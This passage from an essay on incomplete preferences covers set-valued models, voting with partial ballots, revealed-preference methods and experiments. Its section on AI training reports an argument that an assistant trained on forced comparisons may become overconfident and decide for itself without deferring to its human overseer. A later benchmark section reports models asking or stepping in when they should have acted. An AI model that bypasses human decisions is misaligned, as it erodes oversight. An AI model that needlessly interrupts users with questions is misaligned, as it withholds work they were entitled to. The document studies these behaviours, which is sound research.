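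They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a computer assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons and could then carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or leave the decision to the human. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never left the decision to the human. Assistants that kept a distribution often did, and it made little difference which of three methods they used to approximate it. These results support keeping track of uncertainty, but they don't show that a distribution is better than a conjecture set, because the simulations didn't include conjecture sets.

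### Preferences that every compatible model shares

*Robust ordinal regression* applies the set model to options scored on several criteria. An adviser asks the client to compare a few familiar options, then considers every value function of a chosen form that fits the answers. As in Cailloux and Destercke's example, the client *necessarily* prefers one option to another if all these functions rank it higher, and *possibly* prefers it if at least one does.

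Three jobs have scores from 0 to 10 for salary and interest: p has (9, 3), q has (5, 6) and r has (7, 5). The adviser assumes that the client multiplies salary by some weight w and interest by 1 − w and adds the results. The weight w measures the importance of salary and is not a probability. If the client says that she prefers p to q, then 9w + 3(1 − w) exceeds 5w + 6(1 − w), so w is above 3/7. Job r beats q whenever w is above 1/3, so the client necessarily prefers r to q, although nobody asked her about r. Job p beats r only if w is above 1/2, so each is possibly preferred to the other.

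With more criteria and more flexible value functions, a computer can do the same by linear programming. It finds the largest lead that any compatible function gives q over r. If that lead is zero or negative, r is necessarily at least as good as q. As the client makes more comparisons, necessary preferences can only increase in number and possible preferences can only decrease.

The method avoids choosing one value function arbitrarily from the many that fit, but its conclusions still depend on the form of function the adviser chose. If the client likes a high salary only when the work is interesting, no weighted sum describes her preferences, and r ≻ q may be false. The adviser might discover this if, after a later comparison, no weighted sum fit all her answers. He would then have to allow a richer form of function or treat one of the answers as a mistake.

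### Votes with incomplete ballots

In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang propose considering every way of completing ballots that have gaps. A candidate is a *possible winner* if she wins in at least one completion and a *necessary winner* if she wins in all of them. They think this approach is better suited to voters who have a complete ranking that nobody has fully recorded than to voters who refuse to compare candidates.

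In an example adapted from theirs, three voters rank x₁ first. Four others rank x₃ above x₂ and x₂ above x₁ but have not yet placed x₄. The plurality rule counts only first places, so each of these four votes will go to x₃ or x₄. If all four go to the same candidate, that candidate wins by four to three. If they split evenly, x₁ wins with three votes to two each for x₃ and x₄. So x₁, x₃ and x₄ are all possible winners, but none is a necessary winner. x₂ cannot win because every voter ranks another candidate above it.

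Konczak and Lang claimed that a computer can quickly find both kinds of winner for every *positional scoring rule*, which awards points for each place on a ballot. Their test for possible winners compares a candidate's highest possible score with each rival's lowest possible score, but the rivals may not all be able to get their lowest scores at once. If x₁ has one point, from the only voter who puts x₁ first, and x₃ and x₄ have four points to split between them, x₁ passes the test because either rival could get zero. But at least one of them will get two or more points, so x₁ cannot win.

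Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, corrected the mistake and worked out the computational cost for many rules. Some of their results, and some that they collect from others, are these:

| Voting rule | Can this candidate still win? | Will this candidate certainly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | fast | fast |
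| Veto (fewest last places) | fast | fast |
| Borda (points for each place) | NP-complete | fast |
| Copeland (most majority wins over rivals) | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Single transferable vote (repeatedly drop the candidate with fewest first places) | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

For the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the election. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) reports the full classification for a broad class of scoring rules. Finding necessary winners is always fast, but finding possible winners is fast only for plurality and veto. The two problems differ because a single rival who could overtake a candidate rules her out as a necessary winner, so a computer can check the rivals one at a time, whereas a possible winner must hold off all her rivals in the *same*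 completion.

The hard cases stay hard even if each ballot leaves only a few pairs undecided (at most four for Borda). They become easy when the number of candidates is fixed and every vote counts equally, so the results matter more for choosing among thousands of joint plans than for electing one of five people.

Calculating a candidate's chance of winning can be harder than finding out whether the candidate is a possible or necessary winner. If every completion of every ballot has a positive probability, a possible winner has a chance above zero and a necessary winner has a chance of 1. Xia and Conitzer cite a proof that calculating the chance is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, for plurality, Borda and Copeland when the number of candidates is unlimited. Under plurality, one can still find the possible and necessary winners quickly.

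Someone collecting ballots can stop asking as soon as the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same. Pini, Rossi and colleagues show in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* that even approximating the set of possible winners within a constant factor is hard under the single transferable vote. If the result for each pair of options depends only on how people rank that pair, the person collecting ballots can ignore every option that is no longer a possible winner and finish in a reasonable time. Pini and colleagues also use separate symbols for pairs that a voter has not yet compared and pairs that she declares incomparable. A completion in their model may mark a pair not yet compared as incomparable, so further questions can reveal either a ranking or a lasting incomparability.

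### Letting people report indecision

Many questionnaires do not allow the answer "I can't decide". In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study how leaving out this answer limits what a program can learn about how someone wants an automated system to make decisions. They represent a person by several priorities, each with its own complete ranking. In their example, a runaway trolley will hit either a thousand strangers or the person's mother. The person wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family, but these priorities rank the two outcomes in opposite orders.

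These priorities form a set of complete rankings, but she isn't trying to find out which one is correct. The program has to learn which priorities she has and how strongly each supports one option over another. If it forces her to choose, she may follow one dominant priority, lean towards one side or pick at random, and the program may wrongly treat any of these choices as a settled preference.

Flanigan and Si tested this with simulated people whose priorities each favoured a single known feature of the options. The program updated a distribution over the person's priorities and chose questions whose answers were likely to be informative. When people resolved their conflicts in a way that did not match the program's assumptions, it learned much less accurately by some measures and only slightly less by others. Letting people report indecision avoided this problem and substantially reduced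 the number of questions, even when they did not say whether they were torn between the options or indifferent.

A simpler case shows how indecision can be informative. Suppose a person's answer depends on a single number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She says yes if it is above 0.55, says no if it is below 0.45, and can't decide in between. "Yes" and "no" each rule out about half the range, while "I can't decide" rules out nine-tenths of it. Allowing all three answers gives an average of 1.37 bits per question. If she must say yes or no and tosses a coin when undecided, the average falls to 0.9 bits.

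Some real people may choose the extra answer to avoid effort, and a program that treats this answer as a sign of conflict will be wrong about them. Flanigan and Si give evidence that people can report conflict, but their results on speed come from simulated people who reported it honestly.

### Forced comparisons in AI training

Developers often train language models on forced choices, in which a person sees two answers from the model and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its predictions to adjust the language model. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this procedure is "flawed from the start" because it does not let people say that two answers are incomparable.

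The argument concerns a fully rational person with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. When the two disagree and she must choose anyway, she puts a weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂. This weight averages t but varies a little from one choice to the next. The advantage of x over y therefore also varies, and its average is t times the advantage on u₁ plus (1 − t) times the advantage on u₂. Its spread is proportional to the distance between these two advantages.

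Suppose that x beats y by 10 on u₁ and loses by 10 on u₂, and that w has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average advantage of x is then 2, with a standard deviation of 2, so she picks x about 84% of the time. Between A+ and A, which differ by 1 on both utility functions, she always picks A+. None of these choices is a mistake, but an observer who assumes a single utility function will treat her choices of y as errors and conclude that she is an unreliable judge who somewhat prefers x.

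Benavoli and colleagues model an AI assistant that can act on its own proposal or leave the decision to the human. If the assistant is certain of its estimate of her utility function and thinks she makes mistakes, it expects to do better by deciding for itself. Forced choices can therefore make an overconfident assistant avoid supervision by a person whose judgement is sound. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her keep both options and having the assistant learn several utility functions from her choices. They prove that, if she is rational, leaving the decision to her is then never worse than the alternatives on every utility function.

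The argument shows that forced choices hide conflict, but the proof does not support the phrase "flawed from the start". The data still reveal the average weight t, and someone who believes the person has a stable average may consider that the right thing to learn. The conclusion about supervision also assumes that the assistant is certain of its estimate. An assistant that kept a distribution over her utility function would sometimes defer to her despite the forced data. The loss is most serious if she has no ranking of the two answers, because the reward model then learns a ranking that came from the questionnaire.

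### Whether language models know when to ask

Language models increasingly make choices for users who have not stated all their preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B can recognise a question that the stated preferences leave open. All four did much worse on open questions than on matching questions with a definite answer, and in several settings almost every response to an open question was wrong.

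Many of the errors came from an unstated assumption that the models added. When neither of two bundles was better item by item, all four models almost always predicted that a person would prefer the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. With partial orders, Claude and Gemini often ranked pairs that the order left unranked, using makeshift rules such as counting how many options each item beat. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and declared pairs unranked when a chain of stated preferences ranked them.

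An agent does not always need to resolve a gap it has recognised. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether newer models can identify when a gap matters. The tasks involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. The tasks about preferences left out one comparison, so there were two possible completions. The model should act if some action is acceptable under both completions, and ask about the missing comparison if none is. Other tasks left the group's objective open. Others set requirements that no option could meet, and in those the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. Every task in which the model should ask or propose a change had a close counterpart in which it should simply act.

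OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. It got both tasks in a pair right 85.6% of the time, and all six tasks in a group of three pairs right 65% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should have acted, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Both models were good at recognising when they needed to step in, but they often stepped in when they didn't need to.

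Another comparison used 2,160 of the tasks and varied only the instructions about the form of the response. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of right decisions, and the second is the percentage of responses that also contained a correct action, question or change of requirements.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 / 50.8 | 85.7 / 32.2 | 92.1 / 50.8 |
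| Exact format | 94.6 / 94.4 | 90.6 / 87.1 | 95.8 / 95.8 |
| Exact format and supporting evidence | 97.6 / 97.5 | 94.2 / 91.8 | 97.0 / 97.0 |

The low scores for complete responses under the original instructions are weak evidence about the models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, recognised every case that called for a change of requirements but always left the resulting action out of the field that the checking program read. The improvement in the decisions themselves is more interesting. For a task about preferences, the supporting evidence could be the best action on each completion, so the instruction to provide evidence in effect told the model to write out its conjecture set and look for an action common to all its members.

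The benchmark counts a decision to act as correct only if the action is acceptable on every completion. It gives the models no probabilities for the completions and sets no penalty for asking. A human assistant who was 95% sure of the answer and whose employer disliked interruptions might reasonably act without asking, as the Bayesian did with x and y. The scores therefore measure how well the models reason with a set of completions, and a model could score well but still ask its users too many questions.

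## What observed choices can reveal

A program that advises a user can ask about her preferences, but an economist who studies shoppers or voters usually sees only what they choose. Many economists have concluded from such choices that preferences are complete.

### The revealed-preference objection

A person who says she is undecided still ends up doing something. If she is torn between a job in law and one in philosophy, she takes one of them or neither, and taking neither is also an option. So if "she prefers A to B" just means that she would choose A when B is available, her preferences are complete by definition.

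This version of the objection settles little, because anyone who believes in gaps can define "preference" differently. A better version concerns evidence. If a person's choices from every possible menu fit one complete ranking, that ranking predicts all her choices, so no choice could support the further claim that her preferences have gaps.

If an agent picks one completion of its preferences and always acts on it, no record of its choices could show that its preferences ever had gaps. But people's choices often don't fit a single ranking. People reverse earlier choices, and the order of names on a ballot can affect how they vote. Gaps in their preferences are one possible explanation.

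Defenders of gaps also draw a weaker conclusion from each choice. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) infer only that the person did not strictly prefer any option she turned down. Michael Mandler (2005) allows for this by using two relations, one for a person's choices and one for her tastes. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) describe his model in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, her choices are complete but may be intransitive, while her tastes may have gaps but are transitive where they exist. In the money pump with the two careers, for example, the undecided person's choices can form a cycle although her tastes do not. A critic can still attribute the cycle to a mistake or a change of mind.

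### Telling a gap from a tie

Someone who picks law one day and philosophy the next may find them equally good, or may be unable to rank them. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) showed how choices can distinguish the two cases. Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2020) uses an equivalent definition, on which two options are equally good if exactly the same options are strictly better than each. A and B fail this test because, as in the small-improvement argument, A+ is better than A but not better than B. The test works only if the observer can offer something better. Among the four careers, nothing is better than A+ or B+, so the definition would count those two as equally good until we added a law job with a still larger raise.

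Eliaz and Ok also weaken the usual consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose that a person might choose either A or B when only those two are available, and that she might choose B from a menu of A+, A and B. The weak axiom implies that she might also choose A from the larger menu, but she would not, because A+ is better than A. Eliaz and Ok's condition allows her to reject an option if she might choose another option from the same menu and never chooses the first when the second is available. She can therefore reject A because A+ is on the menu.

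To apply this condition, an observer must know every option a person would be willing to choose from a menu, but a single choice reveals only one. Repeating the choice helps only if her preferences stay the same and she makes no mistakes. Even then, the observer learns only which pairs she ranks, and many different conjecture sets agree on those pairs.

Karni and Vierø measure how wide a gap is. Suppose a person prefers a gamble to any sure payment below $35, prefers any sure payment above $45 to the gamble, and has no preference in between. Her gap in taste at that gamble is $10 wide. They measure gaps in belief by comparing a bet on an event with lotteries that have known odds. If she applies the unanimity rule to every pairing of a probability distribution from one of her sets with a utility function from the other, the width of this gap equals the difference between the highest and lowest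 probabilities she allows for the event. These measures show the edges of her sets but not how she might weight the members.

### Random utility models

Economists who want to assign weights to complete rankings usually start with how often people choose each option. In a *random utility model*, each choice follows a complete ranking drawn from a probability distribution. An option's predicted frequency in a menu is the total probability of the rankings that place it above everything else in that menu. The draws can represent different people or one person's changing tastes.

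With three options, an observer can calculate the weight of every ranking. Suppose people choose y over z 70% of the time, but choose y only 40% of the time when x is also available. The 30-percentage-point difference is the share of cases in which people prefer x to y and y to z, so the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z has a weight of 0.3.

With four options this no longer works. Here are two distributions over completions from the career example:

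| Distribution | Rankings, with a weight of 1/2 each | Do equal raises change which career is better? |
|---|---|---|
| First | A+ ≻ B+ ≻ A ≻ B and B+ ≻ A+ ≻ B ≻ A | never |
| Second | A+ ≻ B+ ≻ B ≻ A and B+ ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ B | always |

Both distributions predict the same frequencies from every menu. If A+ and B+ are both available, people choose each of them half the time. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. If only A and B are available, people choose each of them half the time. The two distributions have no ranking in common, so the frequencies do not determine even which rankings have positive weight. They also do not determine whether adding $1,000 to both salaries can change which career is better. Ruling this out is what earlier reduced the six completions to four.

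Four options have 24 possible rankings without ties. A probability distribution over these rankings has 23 independent weights, because the weights add up to 1. The 11 menus with at least two options provide only 17 independent choice frequencies, so the frequencies generally don't determine the distribution.

Choices between gambles can supply some of the missing information. Suppose we offer four gambles, each with an even chance of one job with the raise and one without: "A+ or A", "A+ or B", "B+ or A" and "B+ or B". Someone with a ranking from the first distribution chooses "A+ or A" or "B+ or B", because they prefer the same career with and without the raise. Someone with a ranking from the second chooses "A+ or B" or "B+ or A". Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices between gambles identify the whole distribution if every candidate obeys expected utility theory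 and ties have probability zero. These choices identify it only as a distribution over preferences, so they don't supply the common scale that a Bayesian needs.

The weights in a random utility model also differ in meaning from beliefs. Suppose a person is 70% sure that she ranks law first, and the same amount is at stake on both completions. If she follows the weighted sum, she chooses law every time, and the fitted model gives the law-first ranking a weight of 1. Now suppose she weights two completions equally, where x is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, y is worth 0 and 10, and z is worth 6 on both. She always chooses z, which neither completion puts first, so no distribution over these two completions could predict her choice. If a person with a conjecture set instead tosses a coin whenever she is undecided, the fitted model will have weights of one half, even though she never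 held those weights.

How often a person acts on a completion matches how strongly she believes it is correct if she draws one at random, in proportion to her beliefs, before each choice. But the Bayesian view doesn't recommend choosing this way. Choice frequencies in a population are even less informative about individual beliefs, since 70% of graduates could choose law even if every graduate was certain which completion was correct for her.

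### Choices between menus

A person who doesn't know what she will want can keep her options open. In 1979 David Kreps used this behavior to infer her possible future tastes from how she ranks *menus*, the sets of options from which she will choose later. If she would rather have two careers available than either one alone, no single ranking of the careers explains her preference, because having both available would be worth no more than having the higher-ranked one.

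In Kreps's model she expects to know her taste by the time she chooses. Each possible taste s has a weight w and a utility function u, and a menu M is worth the weighted sum of the best option on each:

V(M) = w₁ max u₁(x) + w₂ max u₂(x) + …, where x ranges over the options in M.

The weights cannot be separated from the utilities, because doubling a weight and halving the utilities attached to it leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose that the worse career is worth 0 on each taste:

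| | Weight on law-first | Value of law if law-first | Weight on philosophy-first | Value of philosophy if philosophy-first | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Person 1 expects to prefer law, and Person 2 thinks a preference for philosophy is four times as likely, but they rank all the menus in the same way. An observer could tell them apart only by assuming something about the size of the stakes.

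When the options are sure things, the set of tastes is not unique either. Kreps's method also cannot distinguish the two distributions over careers in the random utility example. If each ranking assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 to its options from best to worst, each menu has the same value under both distributions. For instance, a menu with only A is worth 1.5 under both, and a menu with A and B is worth 2.

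Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini solved this part of the problem in 2001 by letting the menus contain gambles. For example, one gamble might give an even chance of A+ or A, and another an even chance of B+ or B. Each gamble is worth 2.5 by itself on either distribution. A menu with both is worth 3 on the first distribution, because the person will learn which career she prefers and choose the gamble on that career. It is worth only 2.5 on the second, because each taste prefers one career with the raise and the other without it, so the gambles always tie. Dekel and colleagues proved that, under their axioms, a ranking of such menus determines a unique set of future preferences over gambles, but not their probabilities. Menu choices can therefore reveal something close to a conjecture set without revealing the weights, though the person may still have them.

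### Disliking an unresolved choice

Keeping options open is useful only if a person expects to find out what she wants. Otherwise a larger menu may confront her with a choice she would rather avoid. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) gives the example of Sophie in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her two children will live. She would very likely have preferred not to have the choice.

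Arlegi and colleagues describe two forms of this dislike. Under *intrinsic* aversion, adding an option makes a menu worse if the person cannot rank it against something already there. Under *instrumental* aversion, an unranked pair matters only if she might choose one of the two options. Suppose a vegetarian can choose a vegetarian meal or chicken, and the restaurant adds turkey. She has never compared chicken with turkey. If her aversion is intrinsic, she likes the longer menu less. If it is instrumental, she doesn't mind, because she will eat neither meat. A second vegetarian meal that she can't compare with the first would bother her in both cases.

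This dislike produces a different pattern from a liking for open options, and also from fear of temptation:

| How she ranks the menus | A natural explanation |
|---|---|
| {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y} | She prefers x to y. |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} and {x, y} ≻ {y} | She expects to find out which she prefers. |
| {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | She prefers x but fears that y will tempt her. |
| {x} ≻ {x, y} and {y} ≻ {x, y} | She cannot rank them and dislikes having to choose. |

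Earlier work by Eric Danan, Ani Guerdjikova and Alexander Zimper (2012) also allows for a person who is still unsure when she finally chooses and who dislikes being indecisive. Arlegi and colleagues connect attitudes toward larger menus to Sen's distinction. A person may value a larger menu if her incompleteness is tentative and dislike it if her incompleteness is assertive.

Someone can also have both attitudes at once, if she hopes to resolve the gap but dreads failing to. The two may then cancel, so she ranks {x}, {y} and {x, y} equally and appears indifferent. A person who shows no liking for open options may therefore still have incomplete preferences. None of these patterns reveals weights, and only the liking for open options reveals a set of possible tastes.

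### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

An experiment could distinguish a conjecture set from a probability distribution over completions by giving people evidence that makes one completion more likely without ruling any out. A Bayesian might then change her choice, while a person who used only the set would still consider the same options permissible. Experimenters have mostly tested the simpler question of whether people avoid choosing when they can.

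Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) applied Kreps's idea by letting people pay a small fee to postpone a choice between risky options. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with headsets. As Nielsen and Rigotti report, one group had to choose a headset at once, and the other could pay a small fee to wait until the end of the experiment. In the second group, 35% of subjects paid to wait at least once, and the group's choices were more consistent than the first group's. Both designs provide evidence of unsettled preferences, but they don't distinguish between the two models, because a Bayesian will also pay for time to think if the expected gain is greater than the cost.

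Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) studied choices between bets with known and unknown probabilities and let people leave the choice to chance, which comes closer to separating the models. A Bayesian values a coin toss between x and y at the average of their weighted sums, so she never prefers the toss to both options. A person who follows minimax regret can prefer the toss to both, because it can halve her largest regret. But people may also toss a coin because they are indifferent or enjoy gambling. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that some subjects randomised because their preferences were incomplete, and others because they like to randomise. The gaps in subjects' preferences concerned the probabilities of the bets as well as tastes, so the experiment doesn't establish that anyone held a set of completions without weights.

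The share of people who appear undecided depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments from the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", and about 10% of subjects showed indecision. In a later study, people had to give an answer but could mark it as unsure, and 87% did so at least once.

### Paying people by their estimated preferences

Nielsen and Rigotti wanted to give people a reason to admit indecision without choosing for them. Their main sample was 639 people recruited online. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it was not. One reference gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Subjects compared each reference gamble with 25 other gambles. They could prefer either gamble, rank the two the same, or answer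 "I don't know how I rank" them. They also made all 50 comparisons in a forced version, where they had to prefer one gamble or the other.

In the unforced version, software estimated each person's preferences from her answers and ignored every "I don't know". If the experimenters paid her for this part, they gave her the gamble the software predicted she would prefer in a comparison she had never faced. She therefore had a reason to answer when she knew her preference and to abstain when a guess might mislead the software. The experimenters explained the software only briefly, and answering honestly was not guaranteed to be her best strategy. But subjects seem to have understood what the answers meant, because when they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and less than 1% said they didn't know.

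About 39% of subjects reported at least one gap in their preferences, but only in 3.3 of 50 comparisons on average. The share was 76% in a separate treatment with 200 people, where some payoffs were missing or obscured by complicated formulas.

The gaps seemed to come more from tastes than from beliefs. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When the experimenters replaced the dictionary with a draw of known probability, the share reporting a gap was 37%, almost the same as before. Unranked gambles also differed more in their payoffs than tied ones. This fits a person with several utility functions, since attitudes to risk matter more when the gambles are very different, and it fits equally well whether or not she weights those functions.

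Subjects were less consistent when forced to choose. Intransitive patterns made up 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences in the unforced version, or 3.3% when Nielsen and Rigotti also counted patterns with ties. In forced choice, 29% of the intransitive patterns included a pair that the subject had elsewhere called tied or unranked, but so did 22% of the transitive patterns. Ties and unranked pairs therefore explain only part of the inconsistency.

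In 14% of the cases where people had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble when forced. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of. If one reversal is enough to show a gap, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence, because each person had about 45 chances to reverse a stated preference. Even with a 7% chance of a slip each time, 96% of people would reverse at least once. Reversals were also most common on the comparisons where other subjects most often said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. This is better evidence, but random mistakes would also be most common on hard comparisons, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't rule out random choice.

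The experiment shows that some people can identify gaps in their own preferences. It doesn't show whether a set of candidate rankings or a probability distribution over them better describes those people. A person who believed she had a hidden ranking, and gave the candidates for it nearly equal weights, would also say that she doesn't know how she ranks these gambles.

### Fifty budgets

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) look for incomplete preferences without giving subjects the option to abstain. They reanalyse an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three securities, at prices that changed from round to round. Each security paid off in one of three states. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but for the other two they knew only the combined probability of 2/3.

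Two of a person's choices violate the weak axiom for budgets if she buys bundle X when she could have afforded Y, and buys Y when she could have afforded X with money to spare. Nobody who maximises a complete preference and always wants more money would do this. A longer cycle without such a pair could come from a complete but intransitive preference. With only two securities, choices that contain a longer cycle always contain such a pair too, so the third security is needed to tell the two kinds of violation apart.

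Only 20 of the 154 subjects had no violations. All the others violated the weak axiom, and only 25 also had longer cycles that contained no pairwise violation. The median subject had four pairwise violations. Dembo and colleagues therefore attribute the inconsistency mainly to incompleteness, but the data don't require that conclusion. The violations show that no single complete preference guided all 50 choices, which could also be due to carelessness, changing tastes or a fresh draw from a distribution over rankings. The inconsistencies were also small. For the median subject, shrinking each budget by 3.6% in the calculations removes them all.

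In a matching experiment with 168 people and three known probabilities, the median subject again had four pairwise violations. Unknown probabilities thus seem to add little inconsistency, which agrees with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that gaps in preferences come more from tastes than from beliefs.

The data do distinguish a set of distributions from a single one for beliefs about the three states. Suppose the security for state 1 is the cheapest, the one for state 3 is the most expensive, and a person buys most of the security for state 2. With a single probability distribution, this makes sense only if she thinks state 1 is less likely than 1/3. If the prices for states 1 and 3 are then swapped and she still buys most of the security for state 2, she must also think state 3 is less likely than 1/3. No single distribution allows both, because the probabilities of states 1 and 3 add up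 to 2/3. A person who considers several distributions and worries about the worse ones can consistently make both choices.

If we ignore inconsistencies worth up to a tenth of the budget, 44.8% of subjects fit some rule based on equal probabilities for the three states, and 68.2% fit the looser requirements that models with several probability distributions meet. Looser requirements always fit at least as many people, but loosening them improved the fit less for simulated subjects who used equal probabilities and made random errors than for the real subjects, so the difference is probably not just noise. Other single distributions fitted no better on average than equal probabilities.

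This result supports sets of probabilities over events, as in Bewley's model, but doesn't extend to completions of a person's tastes. The models that Dembo and colleagues consider here include a rule for combining the distributions, so they give complete preferences, as the second relation in Gilboa and colleagues' model does.

### Votes for judges in Ohio

Elections usually provide only vote totals, not individual choices. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that totals still limit how many people can have each preference, even without any assumption about how undecided people choose. Suppose that 52% of voters choose candidate A and 48% choose candidate B. Everyone who prefers A votes for A, and some people who can't rank the two may also vote for A, so at most 52% prefer A. By the same reasoning, at most 48% prefer B. The share of voters who can't rank the two could still be anything from none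 to all.

To narrow the range, Beresteanu and Rigotti look for something that affects choices without affecting preferences. In Ohio, the order of the candidates on the ballot changes from precinct to precinct. Suppose that a candidate gets 52% of the vote where her name comes first and 48% where it comes second, and that voters in both kinds of precinct have the same preferences. Only 48% vote for her when she is listed second, so at most 48% prefer her. Likewise, at most 48% prefer her rival, who gets 48% when he is listed second. So at least 4% have no ranking. If each candidate's true support could be up to one percentage point lower in some precincts than overall, the minimum falls to 2%.

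Beresteanu and Rigotti apply the method to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races in Lorain County. These races suit it well because the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, and more than 20% of the people who went to the polls skipped them. Some of these people may have been unable to rank the candidates, while others may have had a preference but not bothered to vote, so Beresteanu and Rigotti calculate the limits under several assumptions about them. They can also assume that registered party members consider only their own party's candidate, which sets a minimum for each candidate's support. Ballot order had a small but noticeable effect on the limits.

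The conclusion that some voters have gaps in their preferences depends on ruling out other explanations. An indifferent voter might also pick the first name listed, so the argument assumes that exact ties have probability zero. A voter who ticks the wrong box, or who thinks the first name is there for a reason, could produce the same pattern. And many voters who can't rank two judges may lack information about them rather than have incomplete tastes.

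Gaps in voters' rankings also change what one can predict about a campaign. If every voter has a complete ranking, a campaign that makes everyone like a candidate slightly more can't lose her votes. But if some voters still can't rank the candidates after the campaign, they may happen to switch to her rival, and her share can fall. An observer who saw her share fall therefore couldn't conclude that the campaign had made people like her less.

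The Ohio method estimates what share of voters might have each preference or no preference. It doesn't reveal which completions an undecided voter considers possible, or whether she weights them.
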